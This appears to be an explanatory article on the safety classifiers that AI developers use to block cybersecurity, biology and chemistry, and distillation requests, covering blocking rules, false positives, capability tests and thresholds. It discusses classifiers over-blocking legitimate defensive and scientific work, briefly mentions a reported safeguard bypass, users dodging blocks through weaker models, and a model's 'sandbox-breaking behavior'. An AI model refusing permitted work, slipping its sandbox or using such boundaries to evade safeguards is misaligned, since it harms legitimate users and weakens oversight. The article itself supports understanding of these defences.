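# Safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and model distillation in frontier AI releases

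## Safety classifiers and the three domains they guard

A safety classifier is an AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that checks the model's incoming requests and its answers, and can stop it from responding. Companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, run these classifiers in a few domains where someone could use a good answer to do serious damage. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published the fullest record of them. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers for three domains: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Most of the published figures on how these classifiers perform are Anthropic's own.

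### How a classifier differs from other safeguards

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic describes the classifiers as separate systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. In refusal training, the developer instead adjusts the main model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, until it tends to decline dangerous requests. Because a classifier is separate, the developer can retrain it, make it stricter or switch it off for a particular customer without changing the main model.

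Offline monitors analyze stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they perform better than real-time classifiers because they have more time and computing power, but they cannot intervene right away. They are useful because they help the company learn, for example, how often harmful exchanges get past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers flag harmless ones.

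Access limits apply before a user enters a prompt. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff manually vet the users who get a model without classifier restrictions, checking whether the organization is legitimate, whether it has complied with the company's policies and how well it protects information. A classifier, by contrast, relies mostly on the text it receives.

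Anthropic uses all four measures together and acknowledges that none is perfect alone. Classifiers also protect only the service that Anthropic runs. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers, and Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that a determined, highly sophisticated state actor could have a significant chance of accessing the unguarded biological capabilities through weight theft or similar means.

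### The path of one flagged request

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a bug in a file server. The prompt goes to the classifiers first. According to an outside account, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a prompt they flag never reaches Fable 5. They should flag this one, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it intends to block in Fable 5.

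What the user sees next depends on how they access the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. According to Anthropic, a developer using the API receives a notice that the request was blocked and the category of the reason, unless they have set up another model to answer.

If the classifiers miss the prompt, they can still catch the exploit as Fable 5 produces it, because they also monitor outputs. If they miss that too, the user gets the exploit, but offline monitoring may still find the exchange because Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. The company can then use the exchange to improve the classifiers. A security organization with approved access to Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the model, could send the same prompt and get an answer.

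### Dual use and uplift

A thief might use the exploit in that example, but so might a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and report the weak points. Such work is called dual use because it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate work from harmful work, meaning who is doing it and with what authorization. A prompt rarely proves who the user is or whether they have authorization.

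Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. These viruses carry gene therapies into cells. Although Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, those in its most capable tier, the Mythos class, outperformed specialized protein models. That ability would be useful both to a gene therapy laboratory and to someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

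Dual use alone would justify blocking a chemistry textbook, so developers also consider uplift, which is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools provide. For example, Anthropic notes that the 2025 safeguards did not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although the safeguards often blocked these too.

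The uplift a model gives attackers changes over time even when the model does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability from December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, a model that found it would have helped attackers a great deal, but a model that finds it today gives them nothing because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Developers therefore have to compare a model with other tools when deciding what to block, and repeat that comparison as the tools improve.

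### The four outcomes of a classifier

Each classifier enforces a constitution, which is Anthropic's term for written rules, with examples, about what to block and what to allow. Every request has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a forbidden request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a forbidden request that it lets through. A false positive is a request that the rules allow but the classifier blocks, and a true negative is an allowed request that it lets through.

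The table below follows 1,000 requests, with numbers invented for illustration. The rules forbid 20 of them and allow 980.

| | Rules forbid the request | Rules allow the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks it | 19 true positives | 49 false positives | 68 |
| Classifier lets it through | 1 false negative | 931 true negatives | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

This classifier catches 95% of forbidden requests (19 of 20) and wrongly blocks only 5% of allowed ones (49 of 980). Yet 72% of its blocks (49 of 68) fall on requests that the rules allow, because allowed requests outnumber forbidden ones by 49 to 1. If the developer makes the classifier strict enough to catch the one request it missed, and false positives double to 98, it will block 118 requests, 83% of which the rules allow.

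*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It blocks requests inside the margin deliberately, but still counts those blocks as false positives because they hit benign requests that it would prefer to allow.

Over-blocking is a wider term than false positive because it covers all blocking of legitimate work, whether the classifier erred or its rules forbade the work. Suppose that 12 of the 19 true positives in the table came from penetration testers working under contract. The classifier applied its rules correctly, since they forbid exploit writing by anyone, but legitimate users still had 61 requests blocked: the 49 false positives and these 12. A more accurate classifier could let the 49 through, but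 letting the 12 through would require narrower rules or an exemption for vetted users.

To release Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and it acknowledged that the safeguards were overly broad. If a biologist's harmless laboratory question went to the weaker model in June 2026, the classifier may have been working as designed. Anthropic's later post on the biology safeguards distinguishes dual-use content, which the classifier blocks by design, from "very likely benign" content, which it blocks to maintain a safety margin. A developer could therefore report a low false positive rate even if its rules block a good deal of ordinary science.

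Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure doesn't show how often they block legitimate requests, because it counts sessions rather than requests, combines correct and mistaken blocks, and averages over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or exploits. The share could be far higher for people who work in those fields. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an outside commentary, said that examples of the cybersecurity and biology filters were already spreading online and that the filters "appear quite sensitive".

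### Why these three domains

In cybersecurity, a model's answer can be directly harmful because exploit code is ready, or nearly ready, to run. Anthropic argues that Mythos-class models make attacks substantially easier and cheaper. These models can also carry out several stages of an attack in sequence, from scouting a network to moving through it. Because attacks can be profitable, the company expects many attackers to work to get around the safeguards.

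An answer about biology usually leads to harm more slowly, because someone still has to carry out the laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic expected that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and its classifiers covered a narrow set of weapons questions. By June 2026 the company no longer trusted such a narrow filter, because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. The System Card concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of replacing the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It also says that this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and that the model could still materially raise an expert team's chances of success.

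Distillation differs from the other two domains because the individual answers can be harmless, such as a worked mathematics problem or a well-explained piece of code. The harm comes if someone collects enough of these answers to train a copy with similar abilities, then releases it without safeguards such as cybersecurity and biology classifiers. A distillation classifier therefore has to look for signs that a request is part of a collection effort, and the subject of the request may offer few clues.

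Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to prevent distillation of its models. It says the distillers are building competing models in authoritarian countries, and its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Either reason would lead to the same classifier, so the classifier's existence is weak evidence of how large the safety risk is.

Fable 5 launched with a fourth classifier, aimed at the development of frontier language models. According to Anthropic, it narrowly targets work such as building the systems that train a large model or designing the chips, and is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic said it was still uncertain how severe this risk is. Interconnects called this classifier the damaging part of the safety story, while accepting the cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent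 with Anthropic's stated views. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the classifier to hand flagged requests to an Opus model, as the others do.

### From narrow filters to Fable 5.2

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. The model's real-time classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the protections and described the step as precautionary. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff spent a year probing Claude models and then supplied indicators for telling worrying conversations from benign ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic later added real-time cybersecurity blocks to the Opus and Sonnet models. These cover activities that are almost always malicious,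 such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

In April 2026 the company restricted access instead. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. It said a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards.

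On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with identical weights. The public got Fable 5 with the new classifiers, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Mythos 5 can therefore still have some safeguards, and two approved users may have different permissions. On Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do.

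Other developers have comparable arrangements. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, ties release safeguards to capability thresholds in areas including cybersecurity and biological weapons.

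Both models were suspended from June 12 to July 1, and Anthropic moved to version 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version reports that the biology safeguards are unchanged, but that the cybersecurity safeguards now allow Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable, but still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

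Version 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These figures include both correct and mistaken blocks. Blocks can fall because a classifier is more accurate, has narrower rules, or misses more. Anthropic's own claim that the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1 would, if true, rule out the last explanation. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

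## Deciding what to block in cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their cybersecurity safeguards during 2026 as tests showed that their models could carry out attacks that would take skilled people many hours. Both companies aim to support defensive security work and try to stop the public from using their strongest models to develop exploits. Tasks such as searching a program for flaws are harder to decide on because attackers and defenders do them in much the same way.

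### Evidence that models can carry out attacks

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it, in 3 of 10.

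The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute's staff also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had network access, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

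Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. By September 1 it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* (2026) designates GPT-6 Astra as the first model at the Critical level.

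Some of that evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but no advice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to develop an attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran code on the computer. The copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

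Irregular, an outside security laboratory that evaluated Astra, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Critical designation therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own expert tests. Outsiders cannot easily check these tests because OpenAI has withheld the product names and technical details. The company says this reduces the risk to systems that may still be vulnerable.

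Anthropic uses a different scale with two tiers of cyber risk, and it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, for models that still depend on human input to complete large operations. It said that the model was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown novel offensive abilities. The model's test results were still strong enough that Anthropic blocked offensive uses in the public version. The thresholds in these policies, like those in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, help a company decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but they do not determine which requests to block.

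### Anthropic's four categories

After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories of request that it trains its cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the category | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Block all requests |
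| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, bypassing a login, moving from one computer to others in a network | Security professionals do this work, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | People use these abilities more for defense than for attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
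| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing logs, responding to an attack | The work improves security and leaves little or no room for abuse | Allow |

The main reason for prohibiting a capability is asymmetry, meaning that it would help attackers much more than defenders. One example is writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Defenders have little need to write new ransomware, so blocking this would hinder them little and could hinder attackers considerably. The same reasoning applies to other malware. Taking malware apart to learn how it works counts as benign because defenders need to understand what they are facing, but debugging malware is prohibited because it makes the malware work better.

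Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques. For example, they may evade security software or copy data out of a network to check whether a company would notice. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. It also says that it may add items to the category or remove them.

High-risk dual use covers the ordinary work of penetration testers. A tester and a criminal may both guess passwords, gain higher privileges on one computer and then move to others. The only difference is that the tester has the network owner's permission, and a criminal can claim to have it just as easily.

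The main model does not assess such claims reliably either. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk work for the general public and plans to offer verified users more permissive access through its Cyber Verification Program. Verification reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. OpenAI notes that someone could take over a trusted user's account, or that a trusted user could work outside the approved scope.

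Anthropic's written rules are least useful for predicting what will be blocked when a request falls under low-risk dual use. The company says it does not consider these activities highly concerning, but it still blocks many of them because they resemble high-risk requests and fall within the safety margin. A security researcher who asks Fable 5 to list a company's public web services may therefore be blocked, even though Anthropic regards such work as more useful for defense than for attack.

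Anthropic excludes some kinds of computer misuse from its cyber classifiers, including cheating in games, automated web scraping, and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Anthropic allows much vulnerability finding because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. It cites the security community's long-standing view that finding a flaw and disclosing it responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and says the US government shares this view. Attackers can also benefit, since they can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Anthropic therefore blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

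A capable model can quickly turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Axios reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Organizations often need days or weeks to install a patch on all their computers. An attacker with such a model could attack them during that time, even if the person who found the flaw reported it responsibly.

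For Fable 5, Anthropic also intended to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning discovering flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Suppose Fable 5 and several other models can all find a flaw in a file server. Blocking the search on Fable 5 would take a useful tool from defenders but barely hinder attackers, who could use another model. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, the block could stop attackers who lack the skills of a top security expert from finding it.

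After receiving a report of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic gave less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, the same task as Fable 5 and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any cyber capability unique to Mythos-class models.

Because the boundary depends on what other models can do, it moves as those models improve, as the Log4Shell example showed. When several developers release models that can find a certain type of flaw, searching for that type moves from high-risk to low-risk dual use, and Anthropic has reason to allow it. A new Anthropic model can have the opposite effect if it finds flaws that no other model can.

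The boundary is also hard for a classifier to apply. When a user asks Fable 5 to check a program for flaws, nobody may know which flaws the program contains, let alone which other models could find them. A classifier that checks the answer can detect the flaw, but it would still need information about what dozens of competing tools can do.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a boundary that is easier to recognize in a request. Any user may ask the model to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the files that computers run. Anthropic reasons that people who search source code are more often defenders, since attackers often have only the binary. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary, such as checking a purchased program whose maker keeps the source code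 private. The rule can also let attackers search open-source software, because anyone can read its source code.

Anthropic's test results suggest why it could relax the rule for finding flaws but not the rule for exploits. In one test, it asked models without safeguards to find flaws in open-source projects and begin exploiting them. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Since the public could already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, allowing this in Fable 5.1 probably gave attackers little extra help. But Mythos 5.1 took control of a program's execution on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on 4.

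The difference was also large when the models started from known flaws. Anthropic gave them crashes in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's usual defenses removed, and asked them to develop exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. These results support a stricter rule for developing exploits than for finding flaws, although they don't measure how often either model would succeed against a fully protected browser.

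Some models may become better than others at finding bugs. Help Net Security reports that an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Many of those bugs would probably count as high-uplift finds under the original Fable 5 rule. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 and still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. If it also keeps the source code rule from version 5.1, the public could use it to find bugs that other models miss.

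### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI introduced stronger cyber safeguards in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model at the High level for cybersecurity, which is below Critical. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

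According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login credentials. It also used automated monitors to detect signs of suspicious activity. People who wanted to use the model for potentially high-risk security work could apply for trusted access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted them.

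For Astra, OpenAI gives more specific examples of what its monitors restrict for users outside the trusted access program, including large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws in one attack. Both examples concern the scale or complexity of the work, while Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 depend more on the type of task and whether the user has the source code. A user searching a single compiled program for flaws might therefore get help from Astra but not from Fable 5.1.

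The companies' rules for exploits are more similar. OpenAI tested whether Astra would write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. For cyber red-teaming, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Astra can do most of this work, so the low figures for ordinary users mainly reflect the safeguards.

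OpenAI also varies its rules by account. It trained Astra with a stricter setting in which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow, and it applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Two users without trusted access could therefore send the same request and get different results. This lets OpenAI be less strict with most users, but it makes the rules harder to predict, and how well it works depends on how accurately OpenAI identifies risky accounts.

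OpenAI based its safeguards on scenarios of severe harm, including an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes multibillion-dollar losses. Anthropic's high-risk category also includes security assessments of industrial control systems and financial infrastructure. OpenAI points out that a user can assemble an attack from individually permitted steps spread across several sessions or accounts. A list of blocked tasks therefore cannot fully prevent such attacks.

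### The objection from defenders

Defenders can object that these safeguards block their daily work, some of which is plainly defensive. Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and studying malware as benign, but acknowledges that its classifiers may still block such requests because of the safety margin. It could reduce these false positives without changing its rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive uses.

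Anthropic says it has made progress on this. To test Fable 5.1, it took a sample of cyber-related traffic from two older models and used an AI system to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic designed and ran this test itself, and the result depends on what the AI system judged to be defensive. The later fall in cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 is consistent with further progress.

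Even a perfectly accurate classifier would block penetration testers. Anthropic agrees that the high-risk tasks are part of security professionals' daily work, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that penetration testing and vulnerability research support important defensive work. Blocking exploit development also hinders defenders who never attack a network. A company with hundreds of reported flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could actually use, and a working exploit is often the clearest proof. OpenAI gives this as a reason for offering exploit development to vetted defenders.

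Defenders can also argue that attackers will use another model. This argument is strong for easy exploits but weaker for difficult ones. In its review of the reported bypass, Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, so an attacker who had to use the older model would lose a real advantage.

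The developers reply that the restrictions are partly temporary and that defenders have other ways to get help. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that it would expand defensive access afterward. Anthropic recommends Opus 5 with verified access for cyber work that Fable 5.1 blocks. All customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which scans their code with Mythos 5.1 and suggests patches for people to review.

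These alternatives are most useful to organizations that can pay for an enterprise plan or pass verification. An independent bug hunter may be unable to do either, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 may not help with an exploit because Anthropic's Opus models also have cyber blocks. Such researchers could lose considerable help in finding vulnerabilities. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery metrics in Mozilla's scans.

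## Deciding what to block in biology and chemistry

Anthropic blocks far more in biology than in cybersecurity. Any user can have Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but most professional biology requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic gives two reasons: it can rarely tell from a request what the user intends, and its tests suggest that its strongest models could help a well-resourced team develop a new weapon.

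### Why a request reveals little about intent

Anthropic gives two examples of beneficial work that involves something dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A chemist asking a model for help with that step would be asking about a toxin's effect on the human body, and a poisoner could ask the same question.

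Anthropic argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that users who openly state a wish to cause harm are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones can present the same work as ordinary research. Some users may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Biopreparat program employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

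In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous, so the science alone would not have settled whether the request should be blocked. Anthropic became more suspicious because the application suggested the researchers were civilians even though the work would take place at a military institute.

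In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help. It banned the accounts of the scientists in its case studies after finding that they had evaded its regional restrictions and tried to obscure what their research was for, though it does not claim that they intended harm.

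### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic measures chemical and biological risk against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon by using the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

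Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly as a precaution, because it cannot easily say with full confidence whether a model has crossed that threshold. It believes the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 provides limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic has not judged any of these models, or Mythos 5.2, to have reached CB-2. Of the cases it has described, Mythos 5 came closest. Anthropic placed it near the threshold and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The public Fable versions have the same underlying capabilities, so these judgments also determine how much the Fable classifiers need to block.

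According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover a model that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which would probably have been enough to cross the older threshold.

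The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called a model replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. A state weapons program may already employ the specialists it needs, but it could still use a model to speed up their work.

Anthropic expanded the safeguards on Mythos 5 and 5.1 to block more than those on weaker models, including Opus 5. It did this as a precaution, without waiting for a model to cross the CB-2 threshold. The case for the broader rules therefore depends more on the evidence of uplift than on the formal threshold.

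### Automated tests of uplift

The viral-shell test mentioned earlier used 1,000 altered shells from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Dyno had not published their sequences, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each model estimated the probability that each shell would assemble correctly. Anthropic scored the estimates by AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

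Each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions. When the models relied only on their own reasoning, every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat a simple application of ESM-2, a specialized protein model. In two other conditions, Anthropic gave them potentially misleading data on a different type of the virus. Several older models then did worse, but Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

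The test measures only a small part of what someone would need to design a virus. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and Anthropic calls the result a necessary but insufficient early indicator. The test also has no human scores for comparison.

A second test, on designing RNA sequences, has human scores for comparison, because Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On predicting how well unseen sequences would work, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of these people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. The model also scored 58% on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with an expert average of about 22%. Both results show considerable skill at tasks with a clear right answer, but neither test involved laboratory work.

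These tests also make it harder to justify the fallback. Since the summer, Anthropic has sent blocked biology requests to Opus 5 because it considers that model less capable in biology. Yet Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 in the two viral-shell conditions with potentially misleading data, and Anthropic describes Opus 5 as the previous best model on the RNA test. If Opus 5 is almost as good as Fable 5.1 at these tasks, blocking them on Fable 5.1 alone barely hinders an attacker. Only a difference in broader research skills, which these tests do not measure, could justify treating the two models differently.

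### Exercises with experts

The strongest sign of CB-2 capability in Mythos 5 came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed every team with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

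Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher because they noticed technical problems that the model had not pointed out, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. The graders still could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. With so few teams, the difference between the two exercises could easily be due to chance. All the teams had access to the model, so the graders could only estimate how much time it saved.

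For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used other scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, 13 of the 16 participants in that scenario thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. The improvement seems to be mainly in speed.

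Anthropic also asked experts to use Mythos 5.1 to develop scenarios for catastrophic attacks and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

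In a trial with Mythos 5, seven chemists with access to the model and three with only the internet worked on plans involving a novel chemical agent. Anthropic reports that the model provided significant uplift over the internet alone. However, the comparison group was very small, and the plans still depended on untested physics and had problems of scale that the model could not solve.

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 mainly because of weaknesses the model showed in these exercises. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and only an expert could spot some of its errors. These weaknesses would matter less to a team that already has good scientists, who could supply the ideas and catch the errors.

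It is unclear whether any of this help would lead to success in a laboratory. Anthropic could not test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced, so it does not know whether they would work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology, and found no significant difference in the primary outcome. This is a reason to doubt that good written advice leads directly to laboratory success. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which were less capable than those of 2026, and a non-significant result does not prove that the models had no effect. The trial is also relevant mainly to CB-1, because CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams rather than novices.

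Outside critics of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with its conclusion but objected that it relied on the opinions of a few experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party review. Outside organizations did help with individual tests, such as Dyno, which graded the RNA designs, and the company Frontier Design Group, which helped run the crop exercise. These roles were narrower than a review of the overall decision with access to all the data. Anthropic had obtained something closer to such a review for automated AI research, when METR, an AI research group, tested Mythos 5 and reached conclusions consistent with the company's own.

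thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either, but asked what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether any realistic test result would have changed the decision.

### From a narrow filter to the August rewrite

Anthropic designed its earlier, narrow filter mostly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. This suited the CB-1 threat, because a novice would need to ask about the weapon itself. A skilled team working on something new could ask for help with research steps that have no obvious connection to a weapon. To hinder such a team, the rules have to restrict some of that research as well.

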